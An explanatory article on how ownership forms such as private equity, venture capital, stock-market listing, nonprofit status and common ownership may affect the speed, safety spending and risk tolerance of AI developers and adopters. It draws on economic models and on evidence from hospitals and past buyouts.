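# How Ownership Affects the Speed and Caution of AI Deployment

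## Owners, control and what counts as aggressive deployment

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) may belong to investment funds, their founders or thousands of stock-market shareholders, while a nonprofit has no owners. An ownership form is the legal and financial arrangement that determines who receives a company's profits and who controls it. Economists have studied for decades how ownership form affects the way firms invest, borrow and treat their workers and customers. It may also affect how soon a firm releases or adopts AI, how much it spends on safety, and how much harm it will accept.

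AI developers, which build models or systems for others, may face quite different incentives from AI adopters, such as banks and hospitals, which use them in their own work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one developer sells to several competing adopters. In it, competition generally pushes the adopters to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the developer may spend too little because it does not collect the full value of its safety work.

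The question of ownership became pressing for developers in 2026, when several of the largest began to move from private to public ownership. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a publicly traded company on 19 November (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed confidential papers for a listing in June and has since moved the date to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). When it filed, OpenAI said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). It did not name the plans, but it was treating its form of ownership as a limit on what it could do.

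Some critics want to change who owns AI laboratories. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes turning the core laboratories into not-for-profit organisations under collective ownership, or bringing AI development under national or international control. The research behind the proposal covers how well such organisations meet people's needs and respond to environmental problems, so it is at best indirect evidence about AI.

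### How each form works

Owners can hold cash-flow rights, which entitle them to a share of the profits, and control rights, which let them choose directors and make decisions. In the simplest company each share carries an equal portion of both, but most of the forms below separate them.

In a private equity buyout, an investment fund buys a company, usually with much borrowed money, holds it as one of its portfolio companies, and resells it after some years. *Private Equity Ownership and Firm Performance* (Strömberg and Thomann, 2026), a review of the research, describes the usual fund as a ten-year partnership. Outside investors, mostly institutions such as pension funds, endowments and insurers, supply nearly all the money. The fund's managers typically contribute 2 to 5 per cent but make the decisions, and the outside investors have little say once they have committed their capital. *Private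 Equity and Capital Markets Policy* (Su, 2022) also lists nonprofits among the possible investors, so the profits of a buyout may pay for a charity's work.

The managers earn an annual fee and a share of the profits, almost always 20 per cent. In an example from Kaplan and Strömberg's *Leveraged Buyouts and Private Equity* (2009), a fund raises $2 billion and charges 2 per cent, or $40 million a year for five years and less after that. If it realises $6 billion from its investments, the managers take $800 million of the $4 billion profit, on top of $300 million to $400 million in fees. The larger sum depends on selling the companies well, which makes the hold period important. This is the time between a fund's purchase of a company and its sale. Strömberg and Thomann put the normal range at three to seven years. Funds have lately struggled to sell, and the consultancy Bain's annual industry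 survey, *Welcome to a New Era* (2026), reports that the average is drifting towards seven years, from a norm of five to six between 2010 and 2021.

The purchased company owes the borrowed money, and the lenders have no claim on the fund. Suppose a fund buys a firm for $100 million, using $70 million of debt and $30 million of its own money. Leaving interest aside, a sale at $130 million returns $60 million to the fund, doubling its stake. If the firm's value falls to $60 million, the fund loses its $30 million and the lenders lose $10 million. Debt typically made up 60 to 90 per cent of the price when Kaplan and Strömberg wrote. In Bain's illustrative American deal, the share is about 36 per cent in 2025, down from about 50 per cent in 2015. With 36 per cent debt, the sale at $130 million earns the fund 47 per cent, and the fall to $60 million leaves it with $24 million after the lenders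 are repaid in full.

A buyout fund has almost complete control of the companies it buys. A typical board has three people from the fund, one or two company managers and two or three outsiders. The chief executive holds 5.5 per cent of the shares on average. Strömberg and Thomann cite evidence that these boards spend more time on strategy and less on compliance than the boards of listed companies.

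Venture capital funds are partnerships as well, but they buy minority stakes in young companies and expect a few large successes to make up for many failures. Their money goes into the company, whereas a buyout mostly pays the previous owners. Because they lack a majority, they protect themselves by contract, through preferred shares. Typically, a fund that pays $20 million for a fifth of a company can choose, when the company is sold, either to get its $20 million back first or to take a fifth of the price. If the price is $50 million, it takes the $20 million, which is twice its proportional share and leaves less for the founders and employees. If the price is $1 billion, it takes $200 million. Preferred shares often carry a board seat as well. Before Anthropic's listing, their holders elected one of its seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Venture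 investors rarely receive dividends. They get paid when the company is sold or lists on a stock exchange, and until then they can usually do little except wait or invest more.

A listed company raises money by selling shares to the public, and shareholders can resell them on any trading day. They earn through dividends, share buy-backs and a rising share price, and can lose no more than they paid. They elect the directors, normally with one vote per share, and in the United States the company must report its results every quarter. Ownership may be so dispersed that no shareholder uses their votes actively. Strömberg and Thomann argue that this happens because rules against insider trading discourage large investors from taking board seats, and because a shareholder who supervises management shares the benefit with those who do not. Index funds, which hold every company in a market index in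 proportion to its size, cannot sell a company's shares over its conduct, so they can influence it only through voting and persuasion.

Some founders keep control through dual-class shares, which are classes of stock with different voting power. If a founder owns 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes on each, and the other shares carry one vote each, the founder has 100 votes against the other shareholders' 90. Anthropic went further by giving its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes through a vehicle that owns one special share, as Wise (2026) reported from the prospectus in *Anthropic IPO Live*.

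A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners, so nobody holds its cash-flow rights. Its money comes from donations, grants, fees, loans and investments. *Private equity ownership and artificial intelligence adoption by hospitals* (Friebel, Arnold and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of nearly $300 billion for the investments of American not-for-profit hospitals in 2023. A nonprofit's board often chooses its own successors, though a founding body or a government may appoint it. Losses reduce the reserves first, then affect lenders and the people who depend on the service. Nonprofits can still respond to financial incentives, and earlier research cited in the same paper found that not-for-profit hospitals did so much as for-profit ones did.

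Two other forms mix these elements. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Investors supply the capital, take the profits and, unless the charter provides otherwise, elect the board, so the status widens what directors may consider without determining who chooses them. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation formally controlled by a nonprofit. A corporate subsidiary, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, gets its money and directors from a parent company, which receives its profits. The parent can fund a loss-making subsidiary for years, but it can also underfund or neglect one. Strömberg and Thomann note that some buyouts involve "corporate orphans", divisions that received too little attention or capital from their parents.

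### Speed, safety spending and risk tolerance

Aggressive deployment means releasing or using AI early or widely, with little safety spending beforehand and a high tolerance for harm. An owner might be aggressive in one of these three ways but not the others. Each needs a measure that an outsider could in principle observe.

| | AI developer | AI adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days between the end of a model's training and its public release | Date of first routine use, or number of tasks in which the firm uses AI |
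| Safety spending | Share of staff and computing power that goes to safety work | Share of AI tools that the firm tests on its own data |
| Risk tolerance | Whether it releases a model that crosses a limit in its own safety policy | Whether AI decisions with serious consequences take effect without a person's approval |

Even speed, the easiest of the three, depends heavily on how adoption is defined. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of American general hospitals used machine learning or other predictive models in 2023 and 2024. Friebel and colleagues counted only full integration of AI into at least one area of a hospital's work, excluding pilots and expansions in progress, and found that about a third of responding hospitals had adopted it in 2024. Asking only whether a hospital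 uses AI is also becoming less informative. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81 per cent used AI of some kind by 2025. Hospitals still differ in how many uses they report, and those with at least one averaged 9.4 from a list of 16.

Organisations seldom report safety spending in their accounts, so researchers count safety activities instead. Among hospitals that used machine learning, Huang and colleagues found that 62.6 per cent checked the accuracy of most or all of their models in 2023 and 70.7 per cent in 2024. The share checking for bias rose from 45 to 56.9 per cent. These figures don't measure how thorough the checks were, and a check could have taken an afternoon or a month. For developers, researchers could count published safety research, but that measure is biased. *Real-World Gaps in AI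 Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial laboratories have a financial reason to avoid or withhold research that could hurt sales of products already in use.

Developers publish policies that set out how they will manage severe risks, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these point by point. One developer's policy scored 10 per cent for risk culture because its only relevant passage was a plan to update its measures over time. These scores measure what a policy contains, and a firm may act more or less cautiously than its policy suggests, so the table records what happens when a model crosses a limit. For adopters, the measure combines what the AI is used for with whether a clinician has to sign off. Richwine and colleagues found 41 per cent of hospitals using AI to recommend treatments and 53 per cent using it for billing, and a mistaken treatment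 recommendation can do far more harm than a billing error.

A firm can deploy AI both quickly and carefully. In *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) examined which hospitals already had a language model built into their patient records in 2024, and how many of their older predictive models they had tested for accuracy, for bias and again after introduction. The language model was in place at 40 per cent of hospitals that ran all three checks on most or all models, 28 per cent of those that ran none and 61 per cent of those that ran exactly one. Inferring recklessness from early adoption would therefore misjudge many hospitals. The checks concerned predictive models, though, and a hospital that tests those well may not yet know how to test a language model.

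### Comparing owners and following a change of owner

Firms with different owners can differ in their use of AI because the owners bought different kinds of companies, not because the owners changed them. This is called a selection effect. Suppose that 80 per cent of venture-backed firms make software, compared with 10 per cent of other firms. Suppose also that 60 per cent of software firms and 20 per cent of non-software firms use AI, whoever owns them. A survey would then find AI in 52 per cent of venture-backed firms and 24 per cent of the others. The whole gap would arise because venture funds invest more often in software firms.

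Private equity funds are selective about the companies they buy. Strömberg and Thomann estimate that private equity costs a company 7 to 10 percentage points a year more than stock-market capital, including the extra return investors receive for tying up their money and the fees managers take. A buyout makes sense only where the fund expects improvements big enough to cover that cost, so the companies it buys were already unusual. Among the hospitals that answered the AI questions in the data of Friebel and colleagues, 83 per cent of those under private equity were in the American South, against 28 per cent of the not-for-profits. Richwine and colleagues found that membership of a hospital chain and the choice of records software predict AI use more strongly than anything else they measured. A study can adjust for region, size and software, but not for traits that no survey recorded, such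 as an ambitious management team that attracted the fund.

Following the same firm through a change of owner avoids much of this problem, since its location, its trade and most of its history stay the same. If a hospital goes from four uses of AI to nine after a buyout, while similar hospitals that kept their owners go from four to seven, the new owner's estimated effect is two uses, not five. But buyers choose when to buy, and a fund may pick a hospital that was about to modernise anyway. The best cases are natural experiments, in which ownership changes for some firms but not for similar ones, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For instance, when a fund buys a chain to get its large city hospitals, the small ones change owner too, although their own prospects had little to do with the deal.

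There has been little time to do this kind of research on AI. The American Hospital Association first put AI questions in its main annual survey in 2024, so Friebel and colleagues could compare owners for only one year and could not follow a hospital through a sale. The association's separate technology survey has covered predictive models since 2023, which gives three years of data through 2025, less than half of a seven-year hold period.

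## What economic theory predicts for each kind of owner

Because data on AI cover only a few years, predictions about owners rest mostly on models that economists built to explain other things, such as corporate borrowing, nuclear accidents and nursing homes. These models can show which way an incentive pushes and under what conditions, but not how strongly it pushes in practice.

Suppose that, under each kind of owner, a company can either deploy an AI system now or test it first. If it deploys now, it has a 0.9 probability of gaining 100 and a 0.1 probability of gaining nothing and causing 600 of harm to other people. If it tests first, it is certain to gain 70. The expected value to society is 30 from deploying now (an expected gain of 90 minus an expected harm of 60) and 70 from testing, so the company ought to test.

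The owner's calculation may differ because the owner may not pay for all the harm. Deploying now is worth 90 to the owner, minus a tenth of what the owner stands to lose. It beats testing whenever that potential loss is below 200.

### Owners with too little to lose

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since nobody can collect more. Such people take up risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

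In the AI example, deploying now is worth 30 to a company with 600 of assets and no debt, so it tests first. A company with 200 of assets can lose only 200, so deploying now is worth 90 − 20 = 70 to it. Testing is also worth 70, so its owner is indifferent between the two. Deploying now is worth 88 to a start-up with 20 of assets, so its owner deploys without testing.

These figures assume strict liability, where a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell shows that this makes the problem milder, because a careful company escapes liability. Suppose that testing leaves a 5 per cent chance of the same harm and earns 72 on average before any liability. Testing then pays only if the owner has more than 360 at stake under strict liability, or more than 180 under negligence.

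Insurance could restore the incentive to take care, but owners with few assets have little reason to buy it. A fair premium for deploying now would be 60, while an uninsured owner with 200 of assets expects to lose only 20. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which deals with the most advanced AI, concludes that governments would have to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer sets the premium according to conduct, deploying now is worth 90 − 60 = 30 and the owner tests. If the insurer cannot tell whether the company tested, it has to charge the same premium either way, so the owner again compares 90 with 70 and deploys without testing. Compulsory insurance can also shut out small firms whose work would have been worthwhile, according to Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

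The incentive to take care ought to be weakest among young companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues this about AI legal services, which early-stage companies with limited funds often provide. Large listed companies and wealthy parent companies have more to lose. But a parent can put a risky product into a thinly funded subsidiary whose debts it does not ordinarily owe, and then the parent's wealth does little to encourage care.

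### Borrowed money

Debt shrinks the owner's stake further. Suppose a private equity fund bought the company with 200 of assets, borrowing 150 and putting in 50 of its own money. Deploying now is worth 90 − 5 = 85 to the fund, and testing is worth 70. The company's assets and the possible harm are the same as before, but the fund now has a clear reason to skip the tests.

In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) argue that an owner who invested $10,000 in a firm and borrowed $100 million would favour long shots, because the owner would keep most of the gains while the lenders bore most of the losses. They use this to explain why nobody makes such loans.

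The formal argument compares two projects of equal cost and equal total value, one of which has more variable results. Shareholders in an indebted firm hold something like an option, because they can either pay off the debt and keep the rest or walk away. More variable results make that option more valuable. Since the total value is the same, the shareholders gain at the lenders' expense. An owner can therefore profit by borrowing on the promise of the safe project and then switching to the risky one, which is called risk-shifting.

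The AI example shows this most clearly if a failure destroys the company's own 200 of assets and hurts nobody outside the company. Deploying and testing are then each worth 70 to the company as a whole, but deploying is worth 85 to the fund, and the lenders lose 15 on average.

Lenders who expect this pay less for the debt, so the owner bears the cost and has a reason to accept covenants (contractual limits on what the company may do). Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could go very far, because complete protection would need rules so detailed that the lenders would practically be running the business. Covenants also protect the lenders, not the public. If the loan is secured on the company's assets, the lenders may collect their 150 before the accident victims share the remaining 50, and then the lenders have no financial reason to worry about the 600.

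Debt can also slow a company down. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with the observation that owners of indebted firms refuse some good projects because the lenders would take the gains. Say a company owes 150 and its assets have fallen to 100. If the owners spent 30 on an AI project that returns 60, the total would rise to 160, and the lenders would take 150. The owners would get back only 10, so they refuse. Managers may also hold back when shareholders would gamble, because they could lose their jobs in a bankruptcy.

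A buyout fund also has to sell the company within a few years, and a scandal could spoil the sale and damage the fund's reputation with later investors. In the example, the fund would test the AI if a scandal would cost it more than 150 on top of its 50 of equity. How much this risk restrains a fund in practice depends partly on what buyers can see. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that an owner with a short holding period can still have reason to invest for the future, because a seller can profit from a long-term investment before it pays off. But a buyer who cannot tell whether a company tested its AI will pay the same price either way, so a seller who skips testing keeps the money saved and passes the risk to the buyer.

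### Venture portfolios

Venture funds like gambles mainly because they hold many companies at once. Suppose a start-up can sell itself today for 3 times the money invested, or carry on with a 5 per cent chance of returning 100 times the money and otherwise nothing. The gamble returns 5 times the money on average. A fund with 30 such holdings has about a 79 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of at least one success, and a single success returns 3.3 times the whole fund, compared with 3 times from selling all 30 companies today. A founder with one company faces a 95 per cent chance of getting nothing and might sensibly sell.

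This preference for commercial risk affects safety only if the long shot depends on releasing early or if failure hurts other people. The 79 per cent figure holds only if the companies succeed or fail independently. If one serious incident turned customers and regulators against AI companies in general, all 30 might fail together, and the fund's position would be much more like the founder's. A fund that has put most of its money into AI therefore has some reason to want its companies to be careful.

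Preferred shares can even make investors more cautious than founders. The fund that paid $20 million for a fifth of a company would get its $20 million back from a $50 million sale, leaving $30 million for the founders and employees. A gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a $1 billion sale and a 90 per cent chance of nothing would also be worth $20 million on average to the fund, but $80 million to the founders and employees. So when a company is doing badly, pressure to bet everything on a hasty launch may come from the founders.

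### Pressure from the stock market

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may invest too little in the future even when investors recognize that they are doing so. Many economists had thought that a well-informed stock market would not reward this behavior, because investors would notice it.

In his model, investors judge a firm's value from its earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by cutting spending that outsiders cannot tell apart from ordinary running costs, though this reduces next year's earnings by more. If investors expected no such cuts, any manager could push up the share price by making them. So investors assume some cutting and discount every firm's earnings. A manager who then refuses to cut makes the firm look worse than it is. Share prices are right on average, but firms are worse off than if nobody had cut.

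Stein's formula gives the most that managers will sacrifice next year to show one more dollar of earnings today:

(1 + r) / (1 − π) × (1 + πα / r)

Here r is the return that investors require, π is the fraction of their own shares that managers will sell at today's price, and α is how much investors' forecasts move with current earnings. If r is 10 per cent and π is zero, the answer is $1.10, which is the efficient amount. If π is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the answer rises to $1.83. For a start-up whose current earnings reveal little about its future, α might be only 0.1, which gives $1.34. Stein therefore expected mature firms to face more of this pressure than start-ups.

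Safety testing looks much like the spending that managers cut in Stein's model, because most of it consists of wages and delay. In the worked example, the company that skips the tests reports 100 nine times out of ten and the company that tests reports 70, and outsiders cannot see why. Investors can easily see a new factory or data centre, and Stein thought managers were least likely to sacrifice that kind of spending. His model therefore suggests that listed AI companies will spend heavily on data centres while cutting back on tests, and that published investment figures will not reveal the cuts.

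The pressure on managers to look good now grows with the threat of a takeover and with the need to raise new money soon. Dual-class shares should weaken it by removing the takeover threat. Being private does not necessarily help. Stein thought that buyouts could increase the pressure because their debt leaves little spare cash, and a private AI developer that needs new investors every year faces a similar pressure. Other economists, notably Michael Jensen, held that the same pressure stops managers from wasting money. A firm's accounts may not show whether it has cut wasteful projects or useful tests.

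### The nonprofit's promise

In Stein's model, managers cut what outsiders cannot see. Customers have the same problem when they buy something whose quality they cannot enforce. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist partly to solve this problem, and Glaeser and Shleifer modelled his idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). In their model, the customer pays first, and the producer then chooses a quality that no court can verify. For instance, parents who have paid for child care may be unable to prove that the centre has hired worse teachers.

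The owner of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved by cutting quality. The head of a nonprofit can only spend the savings on things like better offices or shorter hours, which are worth less to that person than cash. Both suffer somewhat in reputation or conscience for shoddy work, but the head of the nonprofit gains less from it and so has less reason to cut quality. Customers who know this will pay more, so even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to start a nonprofit.

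In the AI example, an owner with 50 at stake earns an extra 15 by skipping the tests. Suppose skipping them also hurts the reputation and conscience of the person in charge, who considers this as bad as losing 10. The owner of a for-profit firm skips the tests, because 15 is more than 10. The head of a nonprofit with the same 50 at stake, who values its surplus at half its cash worth, gains only 7.5 by skipping them, and so runs them.

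A nonprofit's promise is credible only while its founders cannot convert the organisation to a for-profit and keep the proceeds. The promise also becomes expensive to keep when the organisation could make a lot of money, and Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. The more valuable an AI developer became, the more reason it would have to abandon nonprofit status. Glaeser and Shleifer's model also concerns people who deal with the organisation, such as customers, employees and donors. Strangers harmed by an AI system have to rely on the conscience and reputation of those in charge.

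*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and rejects the method of comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers personally gain from cheating. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, raised the concern that nonprofits have weak governance and drift towards serving their most powerful staff. He saw signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches, though all of them still did their basic work reasonably well, probably because they had to compete. A nonprofit AI developer that had drifted in this way would be about as cautious as its leading researchers wanted.

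A nonprofit's reserves may also affect how much care it takes. By Shavell's reasoning, a nonprofit with large savings has more to lose from an accident, so it should take more care than one with little saved. Glaeser and Shleifer mention evidence that Californian nonprofit hospitals saved government windfalls instead of spending them.

### Shareholders who care about harm

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, dropped the assumption that shareholders want only money. In their model, shareholders vote for the less harmful course if the weight they put on harm to others exceeds the lost profit divided by the harm avoided. For the indebted company in the example, testing gives up 15 of profit and spares other people 55 of expected harm (60, less the 5 that the owner would have paid). Shareholders would therefore vote to test if they counted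 a dollar of harm to others as more than about 27 cents of their own money (15/55).

Investors' views on AI matter only if they get a vote. The outside investors in a buyout fund usually don't. Shareholders in a listed company do, and in *The New Corporate Governance* Hart and Zingales describe a dramatic rise in shareholder engagement on social and environmental issues, sometimes in favour of actions that may lower the share price. Where a founder holds most of the votes, the founder's values override those of the other shareholders. Hart and Zingales had doubts about benefit corporations, because courts rarely overrule a board's business judgement and a public mission is hard to enforce.

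Hart and Zingales also described "amoral drift". Suppose that the shareholders would vote to test, and that this decision is worth 70 to them. A bidder who cares only about money offers 80 and announces that anyone who refuses will later have to accept 75. No small shareholder expects to decide the outcome, so even those who care about the harm will sell. The bidder deploys without testing, collects 85 and makes 5. Nobody has a similar reason to do the reverse, because buying a company for 85 to make it test would lose 15. American court rulings and takeover defences now make such two-price offers difficult. Hart and Zingales suspected that the drift still occurs where directors believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price.

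Competition doesn't always make matters worse in their account. If rivals drive prices so low that the harmful method earns little, shareholders give up little by refusing it. The harder case is when a rival would take the business and do the harm anyway.

### Races, and investors who own the rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a contest of that kind, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus caution wins. The winner's level of caution is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing.

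Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one is ahead by 0.2. When enmity is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a caution of 0.3, the follower would overtake it by dropping to just under 0.1, because it prefers a 10 per cent chance of a safe victory to certain defeat. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a caution of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.5 the leader can go up to 0.4, and with enmity at 0.2 it can take every precaution.

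Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can each increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Their model does not include profit. People at a nonprofit who think their rivals are reckless may mind losing as much as a company competing for market share does, so a race can reduce caution under any form of ownership.

The teams in that model choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximising firms adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms always race if the risk is low, can sustain only a slower, mutually restrained pace if it is high, and may do either in between. Restraint is easier to sustain for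 firms that are more patient or that count some of the harm to society. Private equity investors require returns well above those of the stock market, so the model implies that firms owned by private equity funds would race in more situations than listed firms.

The two models seem to disagree about openness. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The results differ because of timing. In Armstrong's one-off contest, a team that learns about its rival can see how much caution it must give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep making decisions and can respond when they see a rival speed up, which makes speeding up less tempting.

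An investor with equal shares in two racing companies does not mind which one wins, so the investor's enmity in the race model is zero. Economists call this common ownership. Hart and Zingales note that such owners care about the combined value of their companies, which helps avoid some coordination failures but can also let rivals exploit a joint monopoly without ever agreeing to. In the worked example, suppose 40 of the 100 from deploying now comes from a rival's customers, and none of the 70 from testing does. A fund that owns only one company, with 50 at stake, still compares 85 with 70, so it deploys now. An owner of both companies compares 49 (0.9 × 60, less 5) with 70, so it tests.

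Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI laboratories that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 4 per cent. That payoff leaves out customers and the public, so the rule is close to what a selfish owner of all three would choose.

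The figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a published scenario and set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the racing period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces that speed. In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow down by less, so one cautious owner achieves far less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

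In practice, common owners such as index funds and venture funds rarely control the firms they invest in. Common ownership could also reduce safety spending among firms that adopt AI. In Tsoy's model, the adopter pays for its own accidents, so safer AI lowers its costs and helps it win customers from competitors. Someone who owned all the competitors would gain nothing from moving customers between them and would spend less on safety. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, while Gan's covers catastrophes.

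Gan, Tsoy, and Fudenberg and Koh do not distinguish between kinds of investor, so applying their results to particular forms of ownership requires inference. The table shows what the mechanisms imply for each form when there is no race. A race would increase speed and reduce caution for every form.

| Ownership form | Speed | Safety spending | Risk tolerance | What pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
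| Private equity buyout | Fast if AI pays off before resale | Low if buyers cannot see it | High, since little of the money at risk is the fund's | Fear of scandal at resale; covenants; debt that blocks new projects |
| Venture-backed company | Fast | Low | High, with few assets and many other holdings | Preferred shares that favour a safe sale; an incident that hurts every AI holding |
| Listed company with dispersed shareholders | Fast, above all in visible investment | Low for tests that outsiders cannot see | Moderate, since large assets are at stake | Shareholders who vote against harm |
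| Listed company under a founder's control | Depends on the founder | Less exposed to market pressure | Depends on the founder | The founder's wealth sits in one company |
| Nonprofit | Slower | Higher | Lower | Weak supervision; small reserves; pressure to convert |
| Public benefit corporation | Close to a for-profit with the same investors | Slightly higher at most | Close to a for-profit with the same investors | Directors who take the mission seriously |
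| Corporate subsidiary | Depends on the parent | Depends on the parent | Low if the parent would pay for harm, high if it would not | Damage to the parent's reputation |
| Rivals with the same owners | Slower for developers | Higher for developers, lower for competing adopters | Lower for shared catastrophes | Owners without control; the temptation to raise prices |

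## Evidence from private equity buyouts before AI

Theory predicts that a private equity fund will push a company to adopt AI quickly if the gains arrive before resale, and to spend little on safety measures that the next buyer cannot see. Funds bought restaurants, factories, nursing homes and hospitals long before today's AI, and researchers have measured how technology, staffing and accidents changed after those buyouts.

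Most of these studies track companies before and after a buyout and compare them with similar companies that no fund bought, a method called difference-in-differences. The results can still be biased because funds do not choose companies at random.

### Technology and productivity

Agrawal and Tambe (2016), in *Private equity and workers’ career paths*, used the CVs of American job-seekers to track companies’ spending on technology. They analysed a random tenth of about 23 million work histories from a job website, counting the information technology (IT) workers who joined each company every year, before and after any buyout. Their data covered 4,193 buyouts, about a third of the American deals in the period. Hiring of IT workers rose by about 3 to 7 per cent after a buyout, relative to other companies in the same years.

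The increase was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero for buyouts between 1995 and 2000, but estimates for later buyouts reach about 10 per cent. Funds seem to have adopted internet-era technology once its spread was well under way. Agrawal and Tambe describe a fund that bought a supermarket chain in 2007 and installed a new data system for managing stock and setting prices, which took months of work and raised profits considerably. If funds treat AI the same way, they will be quick to copy uses that are already profitable and slow to try unproven ones.

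Agrawal and Tambe matched each employee of a bought company with four people of similar background who had joined similar companies. The employees of bought companies later spent 6 to 8 percentage points more of each year in work than their matches. The gain was 17 points at companies that had raised their IT hiring by more than average, and there was no clear gain at the others. The gain also appeared only among people who stayed at least 1.3 years after the buyout, which the researchers take to be the time needed to learn the new systems.

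The data leave out people who don't look for work online, and funds may have chosen companies whose managers already planned to modernise. The researchers also checked whether funds had chosen companies with better staff. This seems unlikely, because people who left those companies before the buyout had much the same later careers as their matches. For AI, the study is evidence only about the speed of deployment, since a count of IT hires does not show whether anyone tested the systems they built. The benefit to workers may not carry over to AI. The software of the 2000s made people who analyse data and solve problems more valuable, but AI can do part of that work itself.

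Productivity after a buyout depended heavily on what kind of company the fund bought. *The (Heterogeneous) Economic Effects of Private Equity Buyouts* (Davis, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) identified 9,794 American buyouts between 1980 and 2013. It followed about 3,600 of the companies through census records for two years after the deal and compared each with companies of similar industry, size and age that never had a buyout.

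Average employment hardly changed, but it fell by 12 per cent where the fund had taken a listed company private and rose by 15 per cent where the company was already private. About two-thirds of that rise came from buying other businesses. Revenue per worker, the measure of productivity, rose by about 11 per cent at the companies that were already private. The estimate for formerly listed companies is 28 per cent, but the true figure could lie anywhere from slightly below zero to 60 per cent. The estimate for divisions that funds bought from larger corporations is negative, but zero is within the margin of error.

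Productivity also rose more after buyouts made when credit was tight. Davis and colleagues measured credit conditions by the gap between the interest rate on risky corporate bonds and a short-term bank rate, which widens when credit tightens. When the gap was one standard deviation wider at the time of the deal, productivity rose by about 26 percentage points more. They suggest that a fund can earn its return on cheap credit by borrowing more and paying out dividends, but has to improve the company when loans are expensive. Buyouts today typically use less debt than they did ten years ago. If they are right, funds now depend more on improving operations, and AI is an obvious tool to try.

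Results varied by fund. Fund managers whose companies added jobs unusually fast in one five-year period tended to see the same in the next, but the link was weak. A lead of 10 percentage points in one period predicted a lead of about 1.2 points in the next. Agrawal and Tambe found that workers gained only under funds with a record of raising IT hiring. So private equity includes some owners who invest heavily in technology and others who rarely do.

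The data on productivity stop in 2013, and the results may not have lasted. *Desperate Capital Breeds Productivity Loss* (Mittal, 2023), which also used confidential census data, found that buyouts raised productivity until 2011 and substantially lowered it afterwards. The decline was worst at companies whose money came mainly from the most underfunded public pension schemes. The expectation that a buyout will bring competent modernisation, with or without AI, is therefore based mostly on deals from before the decline.

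### Cleaner kitchens and fewer injuries

Restaurants provide unusually good evidence that a buyout can itself improve safety. In *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts*, Bernstein and Sheen (2014; journal version 2016) used Florida health inspection records to study restaurant chains that funds bought between 2002 and 2012. They noted in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2016) that every American restaurant is regulated and that inspections capture what staff do in each outlet. After a buyout, the restaurants became cleaner, safer and better maintained.

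The comparison group makes the study persuasive. Many chains own some of their outlets and license others to franchisees, who run them independently. A fund that buys a chain controls the outlets the chain owns but has little say over the franchised ones, although both carry the same brand. The outlets under the fund's control improved more than the franchised ones. If the fund had picked a chain that was about to improve anyway, both kinds should have improved equally. The acquired chains also cut their staff slightly and lowered menu prices, so saving money was compatible with running cleaner kitchens.

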